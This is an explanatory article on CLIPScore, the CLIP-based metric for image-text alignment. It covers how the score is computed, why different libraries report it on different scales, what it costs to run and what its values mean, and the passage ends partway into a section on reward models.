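# CLIPScore: how it measures the fit between a text and an image, what it is used for, and what distorts it

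## What is CLIP, and why was a score built on it?

CLIPScore measures how well an image and a text match. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed it to judge machine-written image captions without needing human-written captions for comparison. Other researchers soon began using it to measure how well the images that text-to-image models generate match their written prompts, and it is now better known for this use. The score is computed with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. Many of the score's oddities come from how CLIP works.

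### Embeddings and the angle between them

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. In ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used, the embedding of any image or text has 512 numbers.

The image encoder of ViT-B/32 takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. A transformer, a type of network that relates every part of its input to the other parts, then turns the 49 patches into a single list of numbers. The text encoder is also a transformer, and its input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 49,000. OpenAI trained several such pairs of encoders in different sizes, and papers that report a CLIPScore usually name the pair they used, called the backbone. ViT-L/14 is a larger backbone that is also very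 common.

A single entry in an embedding need not mean anything to a person. The useful information is in how two embeddings lie relative to each other, and the standard measure of that is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

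Suppose embeddings had only two entries. A photograph of a dog has the embedding (3, 4) and the text "a dog" has (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, each length is 5, and the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The text "a bus" has (4, −3). Its dot product with the photograph is 12 − 12 = 0, so the two are at right angles and the similarity is 0. A text at (−3, −4) would point directly away from the photograph and have a similarity of −1, the minimum. Doubling the embedding of "a dog" to (8, 6) leaves its similarity at 0.96, because the dot product and the length of the text embedding both double. *VLEU* (2024), a paper on evaluating image generators, gives this insensitivity to magnitude as a reason for using cosine similarity.

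### How OpenAI trained CLIP

Without training, the two encoders would place a picture of a dog and the word "dog" at unrelated points. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them to place matching images and texts close together, using 400 million image-text pairs from the public web. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms and took at most 20,000 pairs per term. The text that already accompanied each image served as its label, so nobody had to label the images for the purpose.

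Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict an image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur, regardless of order. Predicting the exact words is hard because many different texts can accompany the same picture. Picking the right text from a set of candidates is easier, and switching to that task improved efficiency by a further factor of four.

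The line-up was large. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, so every image had one true partner and 32,767 false ones. A batch of three pairs is enough to show the mechanism. Say that it holds photographs of a dog, a bus and a bowl of soup, each with its caption. The encoders produce three image embeddings and three text embeddings, and the program computes all nine cosine similarities. The values here are invented:

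| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus" | "a bowl of soup" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog photograph | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bus photograph | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Soup photograph | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The true pairs are on the diagonal. The program multiplies every entry by a scaling factor that CLIP learns during training (10 in this example). It then raises *e* to each value and divides by the row's total, which converts each row into shares that add up to 1. The dog row becomes 84%, 11% and 4%, which is good because most of the weight falls on the right caption. The soup row becomes 16%, 42% and 42%, so with these encoders the soup photograph fits "a red bus" exactly as well as it fits its own caption.

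The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the share on the true partner. It is 0.17 for the dog photograph and 0.86 for the soup. The program then repeats the calculation down the columns, comparing each text with the three photographs, and averages the two directions, which is why the loss is called symmetric. The two directions can disagree. Here, 67% of the weight for the caption "a bowl of soup" is on the right photograph, even though the calculation for that photograph does not single out the caption. The loss for the whole batch is 0.44, compared with 1.10 for encoders that could not tell the three pairs apart.

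Training now adjusts both encoders slightly to raise the diagonal entries and lower the other six, pushing down hardest on the entry for the soup photograph and the red bus caption. It then repeats this with the next batch. Radford and colleagues went through the 400 million pairs 32 times.

CLIP's two encoders run separately, and the only connection between them is a dot product of their outputs. In Radford and colleagues' pseudocode, the program first scales each embedding to length 1, so the dot product of the two embeddings equals their cosine similarity. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper on image generation, likewise describes CLIP as two separate pieces, with a dot product combining their outputs.

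Because CLIP encodes pictures and texts separately, it can encode a picture once and compare it with any number of texts, which saves computation. But the image encoder has to compress the picture into an embedding of a few hundred numbers without information about the text. If a prompt calls for four candles and the embedding doesn't record how many candles the picture shows, the comparison can't check the number, because it uses only the embeddings.

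### The trouble with judging captions by other captions

In early 2021 the standard way to grade a caption-writing program was to compare its captions with references, which are captions people had written for the same images. Three of these reference-based metrics are very common. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in the program's caption also occur in the references, with a penalty for brevity. CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) also compares phrases of one to four words, but gives less weight to phrases that appear across many images. SPICE (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) uses a parser to turn captions into objects, attributes and relations, and measures the overlap between those.

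Anderson and colleagues used two pairs of captions to show why matching phrases is a poor way to compare captions. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share five consecutive words, so phrase-matching metrics rate them as similar. "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" describe the same photograph but share no words. If the first were the reference, a program that wrote the second would be correct but would score very low.

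SPICE did better, partly because it accepts synonyms. Across the systems in a 2015 captioning contest on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgments of overall quality, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr. But SPICE still doesn't use the image, so a caption gets no credit for correctly mentioning something that none of the reference captions mention.

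More reference captions improve the grading, but collecting them costs money. Vedantam and colleagues found that five captions per image were too few to show how most people would describe it, so they had 683 workers write 50 for each of 1,000 photographs. Anyone who wants to grade captions for a new set of images has to collect new references.

Hessel and colleagues asked whether a metric needed reference captions, since people judge a caption using only the caption and the image. Some recent metrics already used the image alongside the references. VIFIDEL used the image without references, but it relied on a fixed vocabulary of detectable objects and generally agreed less well with human ratings. CLIP had learned from open-ended web text, so it was not limited to a list of objects, and it could already compute a similarity between any image and any sentence. Hessel and colleagues used it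 without further training. Their score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by a constant.

The idea caught on. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) describes reference-free metrics as now central to the evaluation of captioning models.

Whether a metric deserves that place depends on how well it agrees with people, and two statistics for measuring this agreement recur throughout the literature. One is rank correlation, usually Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of rated items that the metric puts in the same order as people do, minus the share that it puts in the opposite order. It runs from −1 (the reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order), and many papers multiply it by 100.

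Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the item that people preferred. Guessing gets 50%, so an accuracy of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

### From captions to generated images

Hessel and colleagues tested their score on captions for existing images, mostly everyday photographs but also clip art, news pictures and images from Twitter. The formula doesn't depend on whether the text or the image came first, so it can also score an image that a model has made from a prompt. The score then serves as a measure of prompt-image alignment, meaning how fully and correctly the image shows what the prompt asks for.

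People who built image generators wanted such a number. One earlier method, used in *Inferring Semantic Layout for Hierarchical Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2018), was to run a captioning program on each generated image and compare the resulting caption with the original prompt, using BLEU, CIDEr and a similar metric, METEOR. This method shared the weaknesses of those metrics. *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2019) pointed out that many different captions are valid for one image, so a faithful picture could score badly because the captioning program used other words. The captioning program could also describe the picture incorrectly.

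CLIP let researchers compare text and images directly, and they soon used it to evaluate generated content. In April 2021, the same month CLIPScore appeared, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used CLIP in *GODIVA* to grade videos generated from text, averaging the similarity between the text and each frame. Because they were wary of relying on CLIP's raw values, they also divided the result by the similarity between the text and a real video, and had 200 people compare the videos. By the end of that year, Nichol and colleagues were scoring generated images with CLIP.

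By May 2022 the practice was routine. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, which introduced Google's image generator Imagen, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) listed the CLIP score and FID as the field's two key automated measures. FID measures realism by comparing generated images with real ones. For the CLIP score they cited Hessel and colleagues, whose paper is about captions. They also warned that CLIP is ineffective at counting, which was one reason they used human raters.

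The score has remained in use since. Google's report on a later model, *Imagen 3* (2024), used CLIP to represent one of three main families of alignment metrics; the other two use larger vision-language models. *TempViz* (2026), which tests image generators on their knowledge of time, called CLIPScore established and widely used. *LogicVal* (October 2026) included it among the three widely used metrics it compared with its own.

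The original evidence, which comes from judging captions, may only partly carry over to judging image generators. Judging captions means comparing several texts for one image, along a row of the table of nine similarities, whereas judging generators means comparing several images for one text, down a column. CLIP was trained in both directions, which is a good reason to expect the reversed use to work to some extent. But success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other. In the table, the soup caption is most similar to its own photograph, but that photograph is not most similar to its own caption. Comparing down a column is probably also harder in practice, because several generators given the same prompt tend to produce versions of the same scene, perhaps with the colours of two objects swapped in one of them, whereas a random batch of web images mostly shows quite different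 things.

So the reversed use needed its own test, and *Imagen Editor and EditBench* (2022), a study of models that fill in part of an image according to a text, provided an early one. People chose the better of two images generated for the same prompt, and CLIPScore agreed with them in 68% to 76% of pairs, depending on the type of prompt, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

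## How is CLIPScore computed, and why do papers report different scales?

Every version of CLIPScore starts from the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text. The versions differ in the constant they multiply the cosine by, the CLIP model they use, and how they prepare the text. Papers may therefore report 0.30, 0.75 or 30 for an equally good match.

### The calculation in the original paper

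Suppose that a captioning program has described a photograph as "a dog on a beach". Hessel and colleagues would score the caption like this:

1. Resize the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels for the image encoder of ViT-B/32.
2. Put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, which gives "A photo depicts a dog on a beach".
3. Run the image encoder on the photograph and the text encoder on the sentence. Each produces an embedding of 512 numbers.
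4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Say that it is 0.30.
5. If the cosine is negative, replace it with zero. Here it stays at 0.30.
6. Multiply by 2.5. The score is 0.75.

With *v* for the image embedding and *c* for the caption embedding, the formula is:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

A captioning program's score is the average over all its captions. If the program wrote two more captions, with cosines of 0.20 and 0.34, their scores would be 0.50 and 0.85, and the program's average would be 0.70.

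Step 2 is optional. Hessel and colleagues recommend the prefix because it slightly improved the score's correlation with human ratings, and "A photo of" also worked well. They also tried more elaborate calculations that matched image regions with individual tokens, but these did no better than a single cosine.

### Where the 2.5 comes from

Hessel and colleagues found that the cosines ViT-B/32 produced for four collections of images and captions ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, with no negative values. Multiplying the cosines by 2.5 stretches that range to 0–1.

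The constant was meant to make CLIPScore easier to read beside the other metrics in captioning papers, most of which use a scale from about 0 to 1. For example, the sample output of Hessel's evaluation code on GitHub lists a CLIPScore of 0.528, a CIDEr of 0.600 and a METEOR of 0.195. Without the constant, the CLIPScore would be 0.211. The rescaled score can still exceed 1, since a cosine of 0.44 would give 1.1.

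Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the choice of constant has no effect on rank correlation or pairwise accuracy. It does change the size of the gaps between scores. A difference of 0.02 between two cosines becomes 0.05 on Hessel and colleagues' scale, which multiplies by 2.5, and 2 points on a scale that multiplies by 100.

The constant suits only ViT-B/32, and CLIP's training explains why another backbone could need a different one. The loss depends only on how much higher the similarity of a true pair is than the similarities of the false pairs. In the earlier table with the dog, the bus and the soup, adding 0.1 to all nine entries would change neither the shares in the dog row (84%, 11% and 4%) nor the loss. Two backbones can therefore be equally good at picking out the right caption and still produce cosines in different ranges. Hessel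 and colleagues warned that this might happen with ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had not yet released.

### RefCLIPScore, for captions that have references

Where people have already written reference captions for an image, it would be wasteful to ignore them. Hessel and colleagues' second metric, RefCLIPScore, uses both the image and the references. The program runs each reference through the text encoder, computes its cosine with the caption under test, and keeps only the highest of these cosines. RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of that number and the CLIPScore:

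RefCLIPScore = 2 × S × R / (S + R)

Here *S* is the CLIPScore and *R* is the highest cosine similarity between the caption and any reference caption, with negative values set to zero. For a CLIPScore of 0.75 and a highest reference similarity of 0.80, the result is 1.2/1.55, or 0.774.

A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs than an ordinary average does. If the best reference cosine were only 0.20, RefCLIPScore would fall to 0.316, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.475. A caption therefore needs to fit the image and resemble at least one reference to score well. RefCLIPScore sets negative cosines to zero because the harmonic mean would otherwise divide by zero for inputs such as 0.5 and −0.5.

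The 2.5 makes scores easier to read, but in RefCLIPScore it also affects how much weight the image gets relative to the references. Two texts about the same thing usually have a much higher cosine than a text and a picture of it. Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the metric's documentation in the software library TorchMetrics, includes an example in which two sentences about the death of a chef in San Francisco have a cosine of 0.914. Without the multiplication by 2.5, the image part would nearly always be the smaller number and would dominate the result. Hessel and colleagues kept the constant so that the image and the references would have roughly equal weight.

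Changing the constant can change which caption gets the higher RefCLIPScore. Suppose caption A has a cosine of 0.30 with the image and 0.60 with its best reference, while caption B has 0.25 and 0.80. With the constant, A gets 0.667 and B gets 0.702. Without it, A gets 0.400 and B gets 0.381. A RefCLIPScore computed with another constant is therefore a different metric, and its scores can't be converted to the original scale.

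### What libraries and papers actually compute

Some software follows the original closely. The CLIPScore module in one library of image-quality metrics (Chen, *Source code for pyiqa.archs.clipscore_arch*) uses ViT-B/32, the prefix "A photo depicts" and the constant 2.5 by default.

Lightning AI's TorchMetrics computes the score as max(100 × cosine, 0), adds no prefix to the text, and uses ViT-L/14 by default. Its documentation describes the score as lying between 0 and 100, "the closer to 100 the better". The formula does allow that range, but a newcomer could easily mistake a score of 35 for a poor one. A cosine of 0.35 was near the top of the range Hessel and colleagues observed with ViT-B/32.

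Hugging Face's *Evaluating Diffusion Models*, a guide to testing image generators, uses TorchMetrics but replaces the default CLIP model with ViT-B/16. So readers can't always tell which CLIP model a paper used from the name of the library.

According to PyPI's *CLIP Score for PyTorch*, the small package clip-score multiplied the cosine by 100 until April 2025 and now returns the plain cosine. Scores in two papers that cite the package can therefore differ by a factor of 100. The package's page credits the score to OpenAI's original CLIP paper, not to Hessel and colleagues, which may be why the package uses neither the factor of 2.5 nor the prefix. Many people evidently use "CLIP score" for any similarity computed with CLIP.

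The evaluation script of the image generator CrossFlow, hosted on Hugging Face, keeps only part of the original recipe. It uses ViT-B/32, but it sets the constant to 1, leaving 2.5 in a comment, and adds the prefix only if the user turns it on. Eval-Learn's *CLIP Score* describes another way to get a scale of about 100. That library reports the output of CLIP itself, which is the cosine multiplied by the scaling factor that CLIP learned in training. The factor was 10 in the earlier example with three photographs, but it is about 100 in OpenAI's released models.

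Research papers also use different scales. *L-CLIPScore* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies the original formula, with its factor of 2.5, to a compressed CLIP model. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports scores between 0.67 and 0.86 for generated images. These would be implausibly high for plain cosines, so they almost certainly include the factor of 2.5, which would put the cosines at about 0.27 to 0.34.

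The last column of this table shows what each version would report for a cosine of 0.30:

| Version | Backbone | Prefix | Multiplier | Reported value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hessel and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | "A photo depicts" | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Chen's pyiqa module | ViT-B/32 | "A photo depicts" | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Lightning AI's TorchMetrics | ViT-L/14 | None in the formula | 100 | 30 |
| Hugging Face's guide | ViT-B/16 | None added | 100 | 30 |
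| clip-score on PyPI, since April 2025 | ViT-B/32 | None documented | 1 | 0.30 |
| CrossFlow script on Hugging Face | ViT-B/32 | Off by default | 1 | 0.30 |
| Li and colleagues | Compressed ViT-B/32 | None documented | 2.5 | 0.75 |

Dividing a score by its multiplier gives back the cosine, so 0.75 with a multiplier of 2.5 and 30 with a multiplier of 100 both correspond to a cosine of 0.30. Scores from different backbones can't be converted this way, because the backbones produce different cosines for the same image and text. Omitting the prefix has a similar effect, since it changes the text that CLIP encodes.

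Software also differs in how it handles long text. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. The pyiqa module and the CrossFlow script cut off the rest without warning. OpenAI's package stops with an error unless the user turns on truncation, as hessaAlawwad (2024) found in *RuntimeError*, a question to the package's developers. TorchMetrics has cut the text and printed a warning since version 1.1.0 (August 2023), according to Lightning AI's *Changelog*.

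How a program shortens a long caption can greatly change the score. A TorchMetrics user reported on GitHub that a score dropped from 26 to 16 once the caption exceeded 77 tokens. The library had kept the first 77 tokens and cut off the marker at the end of the text. CLIP takes its text embedding from the position of that marker, so losing it damages the whole embedding. The user's remedy was to keep the first 76 tokens and the end marker. The changelog lists no fix in any version up to 1.9.0 (March 2026), so it is worth checking for the problem before scoring long prompts with TorchMetrics.

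Hardware makes a much smaller difference. Repro's *Hessel et al. (2021)*, the documentation of a tool for rerunning published metrics, notes that the official code may give slightly different results on a CPU and a GPU. The difference comes from numerical precision, because programs often use 16-bit numbers on a GPU. Near 0.3, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0002 apart, so the second decimal of a single score is doubtful on a scale that multiplies by 100.

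### What a paper should state

Readers can compare a CLIPScore with others only if they know the backbone, the multiplier, any prefix, and what happened to text beyond the token limit. The software's name and version help but are not enough, because users can change the defaults. One sentence can provide an adequate description: "We report 100 × cosine similarity with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, without a prefix, computed with TorchMetrics 1.9.0; no prompt exceeded 77 tokens."

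Scores also depend on the prompts and the number of images, as results in Hugging Face's guide show. The guide compares two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on six prompts, with one image per prompt. Version 1.4 scores 34.91 and version 1.5 scores 36.21, an apparent improvement of 1.30 points. But in an earlier run in the guide, version 1.4 scored 35.70 on the same prompts. Only the random noise from which the generator starts was different, and this moved the score by 0.79 points, more than half of the apparent improvement. The guide cautions that six prompts are far too few, and it is now marked as outdated and refers readers to newer evaluation frameworks.

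Rounding can hide differences of this size. Rounded to two decimals as plain cosines, the two versions would score 0.35 and 0.36, and the first run of version 1.4 would also score 0.36. Papers that report plain cosines need to give at least three decimals, and preferably an estimate of how much the average varies between runs.

The safest way to compare two image generators is to score both sets of images with the same code rather than rely on published numbers. This is usually practical because CLIPScore takes little compute.

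### Why the score is cheap

CLIP saves computation partly by encoding images and texts separately. To compare each of 1,000 images with each of 1,000 texts, it needs 1,000 passes through the image encoder and 1,000 through the text encoder. It then computes a million dot products, each with 512 multiplications for ViT-B/32, which a GPU finishes almost instantly. A model that processes an image and a text together can't reuse its work this way and needs a million full passes.

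The embeddings are also small enough to store easily for later comparisons. At four bytes per number, an embedding from ViT-B/32 takes up about 2 kilobytes, so the embeddings of a million images take up about 2 gigabytes.

When evaluating image generators, however, separate encoding saves much less compute. CLIPScore compares each image only with its own prompt, so 1,000 images with 1,000 prompts need 2,000 encoder passes, while a model that takes both inputs together needs 1,000 passes. CLIPScore takes less compute here mainly because CLIP is small. ViT-B/32 has about 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the vision-language models in newer metrics have billions.

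Riise and colleagues compared CLIPScore with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on an Nvidia H100, a GPU for data centres. CLIPScore took 14 milliseconds per image and used 1.6 gigabytes of GPU memory. LLaVA-OneVision took 500 milliseconds, about 36 times as long, and used 15.3 gigabytes to judge how well an image fitted its prompt. Metrics that ask such a model several questions about each image can take longer still.

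This matters most when a program has to score many candidates. Riise and colleagues compared ways of searching for the best image, scoring up to 390 images for each of 200 prompts, or up to 78,000 in total. At the speeds they measured, scoring 78,000 images would take about 18 minutes with CLIPScore and almost 11 hours with LLaVA-OneVision. Generating each image took 800 milliseconds. Scoring it with CLIPScore added less than 2% to that time, while LLaVA-OneVision added more than 60%.

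CLIPScore's speed depends heavily on how a program organises the work. In 2021 Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 pairs a minute with ViT-B/32 on a consumer GPU, or 15 milliseconds per pair. That is close to the 14 milliseconds on the much more powerful H100, so the GPU's speed was probably not the main limit in at least one case. Loading and resizing images also takes time. Li and colleagues also measured 14 milliseconds for a single pair with ViT-B/32, but a batch of 128 pairs took only 226 milliseconds on a consumer GPU, which is 1.8 milliseconds per pair, or about 34,000 pairs a minute.

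### L-CLIPScore, a compressed version

Li and colleagues wanted a metric that could run on small devices, for example to help blind people judge whether an automatic caption is reliable. They compressed ViT-B/32 in two ways.

One was to share weights between layers. Both encoders of ViT-B/32 have 12 layers. The compressed image encoder has 6 layers built from 3 sets of weights, and the text encoder has 4 layers built from 2 sets. Small additional networks modify each set, so two layers that share weights can still do different things.

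The other was to shrink the table in which the text encoder looks up its tokens. Li and colleagues describe it as 49,408 rows, one per token, with 768 numbers each, or about 38 million numbers. They replaced it with the product of two smaller tables, 49,408 by 256 and 256 by 768, which together hold about 13 million.

Li and colleagues then trained the small model to imitate the large one, a procedure known as distillation. First, each encoder learned separately to reproduce the original embeddings, the image encoder from 1.2 million images and the text encoder from 3.3 million captions. They then trained the image encoder on image-text pairs, with a loss that penalized the small model for giving a true pair a lower similarity than the original CLIP did, or a false pair a higher one. They also tried CLIP's own training loss at this stage, but it hardly fell. They suspect that it needs far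 more data than they had.

The result has 52 million parameters, about a third of the original number, and processes a batch of 128 pairs in 125 milliseconds instead of 226 milliseconds. All of the speedup came from the changes to the layers, while the smaller token table only saved memory.

The compressed model remained fairly accurate when Li and colleagues tested it on three sets of captions with human ratings. The rank correlations with those ratings (multiplied by 100) were 51.6 for L-CLIPScore and 51.2 for the original CLIPScore on Flickr8K-Expert, 33.5 and 34.4 on Flickr8K-CF, and 50.3 and 53.8 on Composite. L-CLIPScore values are probably not interchangeable with ordinary CLIPScores, though, because the model was trained to give true pairs higher similarities than the original CLIP does and false pairs lower ones, while the constant stayed at 2.5.

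## What does a particular value mean, and can scores for different prompts be compared?

With ViT-B/32, an unscaled cosine similarity of 0.30 usually indicates a good match, since Hessel and colleagues generally saw no values above about 0.4. How to interpret such a value for a particular image depends heavily on the text.

### Why a good match scores about 0.3

One reason is that CLIP's loss depends only on how far a true pair's cosine exceeds those of the false pairs, and a small lead is enough to bring the loss close to zero. Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the other 32,767 captions in the training batch. Multiplying the lead of 0.20 by CLIP's learned scaling factor of about 100 gives 20, and *e*^20 is about 485 million. The true caption then gets 99.993% of the weight, and the loss is 0.00007, so raising the cosine from 0.30 to 1 could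 reduce the loss by at most 0.00007.

Real batches also contain captions that nearly fit the photograph, so the loss is higher in practice. But CLIP can widen the gap between the true caption and those captions equally well by raising the true caption's cosine or lowering theirs.

The other reason is that CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named this separation the modality gap, where a modality is a type of data such as images or text. For 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, it reported a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which is large for embeddings of length 1. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) shows that image embeddings also lie much closer to each other than to text embeddings. A photograph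 of a dog can easily have a higher cosine with a photograph of a bus than with the words "a dog".

Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the encoders' random starting weights. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different starting weights produce different cones. Training then fails to bring the cones together. When they shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss went up. The gap shrank or closed only when they trained CLIP further with a much smaller scaling factor, 10 or 1.

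They also trained two small models from scratch. The one that started with almost no gap (0.04) ended with a gap of 0.75, compared with 1.30 for the one with an ordinary start. So the starting point affects the size of the gap, but training can create one by itself. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a simulation that removed the other proposed causes and still produced a gap. Researchers have not settled the details. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews several competing explanations, including conflicting terms within the loss.

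Herzog and Wang do not consider the gap a defect. They found nearly identical gaps in two newer models of the same kind, SigLIP and SigLIP2, although SigLIP2 also learns from comparisons between images. Changing the gap does not reliably improve performance. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a larger gap slightly improved the recognition of everyday objects, while a smaller one improved the recognition of satellite images. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no consequence or remedy that holds for every task. The gap's main effect on CLIPScore is to keep all the values low, which does little harm unless someone reads 0.30 as "30% correct".

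### What the training loss makes the score estimate

What the differences between scores mean matters more than the low range they fall in, and the training task determines that meaning. In training, CLIP has to find the text that belongs to an image in a batch whose other texts come from random pairs. We write p(text) for the probability that a randomly chosen training pair has this text, and p(text | image) for the probability that this text accompanies this particular image.

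If the first text is the true partner, the probability of seeing this batch is

p(text 1 | image) × p(text 2) × p(text 3) × ...

If the second text is the partner, it is

p(text 1) × p(text 2 | image) × p(text 3) × ...

Dividing both by p(text 1) × p(text 2) × p(text 3) × ... leaves p(text 1 | image) / p(text 1) for the first and p(text 2 | image) / p(text 2) for the second. Each text's chance of being the partner is therefore proportional to its ratio.

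CLIP gives each text a share proportional to *e* raised to the scaled similarity, and the average loss is lowest when the shares equal the true chances. At the optimum, then, *e* to the scaled similarity is proportional to the ratio. Comparing texts for one image would allow a different constant of proportionality for every image, and comparing images for one text would allow a different one for every text. Because CLIP uses the same similarities in both directions, only a constant common to all pairs satisfies both:

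scaled similarity = log [ p(image, text) / (p(image) × p(text)) ] + constant

The ratio in brackets equals p(text | image) / p(text). Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text, which measures how much more often they occur together than by chance. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) restates the optimum of CLIP's loss in terms of pointwise mutual information. Averaged over all true pairs, pointwise mutual information gives the mutual information between images and texts. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) accordingly describes CLIP's training as increasing the mutual information between the two sets of embeddings.

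A perfectly trained CLIP would thus rank texts for a single image by p(text | image) / p(text). The table below illustrates this with invented probabilities for a photograph of a pug in a yellow raincoat on a pier. The last column assumes a scaling factor of 100 and a constant that gives the first caption a value of 0.22.

| Caption | p(text given image) | p(text) | Ratio | Log of ratio | Cosine |
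| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A photo from our trip" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| "A pug in a yellow raincoat on a pier" | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.28 |
| "A red bus" | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.17 |

The first two captions are both true. People would write the vague one 20 times as often for this photograph, but it scores clearly lower because they also write it for so many other photographs. The score favours a text that distinguishes the image from others, and a correct text may not do that.

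Real encoders only approximate this optimum. Uesaka and colleagues explain that training may not find the best solution, and that a dot product of two short lists of numbers can't represent every pattern of probabilities. A table of similarities between a million images and a million texts has a million rows, but with embeddings of 512 numbers, every row has to be a combination of the same 512 basic rows. They also tried a richer representation, in which each input becomes a set of weighted points. They trained models on about 3 million pairs and then fitted simple classifiers to the image embeddings. Average accuracy on 13 image-recognition tests was 67.0% with ordinary embeddings and 69.0% with the better of two versions of the richer representation. Because real encoders only approximate the optimum, the formula is best used to predict the direction of an effect, not its exact size.

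### Comparing images is safer than comparing prompts

When several candidate images share a prompt, p(text) is the same for all of them, so the score ranks them by p(text | image), which is how likely each image is to have this text as its caption. This is a reasonable proxy for prompt-image alignment, although it reflects what people on the web write about pictures rather than whether every detail is right.

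The highest possible score depends on the prompt, because p(text) varies between prompts. Since p(text | image) can't exceed 1, the ratio p(text | image) / p(text) can't exceed 1 / p(text). For "A photo from our trip", the limit is 100, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.26 in the example. Even an image that always had this caption would score lower than the pug photograph does with its specific caption.

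A fixed pass mark of 0.27 would then reject every possible image for the vague prompt. For the pug prompt, it would accept images that are only a third as likely as the original photograph to have that caption. A low score can therefore result from a poor image or a vague prompt, and you can't tell which from the score alone. A pass mark set for one backbone also doesn't carry over to another.

Two generators' average scores over many prompts can be compared if both receive the same prompts, because p(text) then cancels out of the difference. If one paper reports 0.31 on its prompts and another reports 0.29 on different ones, the difference in prompts may account for the whole gap.

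### A test against human matching

If scores can predict how well people match varied texts with images, then scores for different texts must be at least partly comparable. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, a study of how often young children see what the people around them are talking about. They used recordings with 325 hours of speech from cameras worn by 19 children aged 5 to 36 months. With ViT-B/32, they compared each utterance with one video frame per second and kept the highest cosine similarity.

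A matching test with 80 people was used to check the scores on 732 pairs of frames and utterances, which covered a wide range of scores, activities and places. People picked either the right frame for an utterance or the right utterance for a frame from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

People did better on pairs with higher scores. The fitted curve reached 50% accuracy at a cosine of 0.25, and this point lay between 0.24 and 0.26 for each of the eight most common activities. So comparing CLIPScores across different texts is informative, and a threshold can be fairly stable within one kind of material.

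But the curve rises gradually. Its slope implies that people matched about 28% of pairs correctly at a score of 0.20 and about 72% at 0.30, so no cut-off cleanly separates good pairs from bad ones. People also began to beat chance at lower scores than CLIP did on the same task, which suggests that CLIP scored some recognisable matches too low. Scores can also be too high, as when "Should I get you a fork?" scored fairly high for a kitchen scene with no fork in it.

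The wrong options were also easy to rule out because they came from other pairs chosen at random. The test shows that the score can tell related texts and images from unrelated ones. Judging whether a generated image got every detail of its prompt right requires a much finer distinction.

The study also offers some support for the idea that specific texts score higher. Longer utterances, such as "Here are your blue shorts with the dinosaurs", scored higher on average than short ones like "Hi baby", and so did utterances with concrete words. But a longer utterance covers more video frames, and taking the highest cosine from more frames raises the score by itself. Utterances with more frequent words also scored slightly higher, which doesn't fit a simple advantage for rare text. However, Tan and colleagues counted frequency in household speech, not in CLIP's training data.

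### Do images lose score for showing more than the prompt asks for?

Even with the prompt held fixed, a better picture may not get a better score. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP marks down images with rich detail that the prompt doesn't mention. They base the argument on this approximation:

CLIPScore ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

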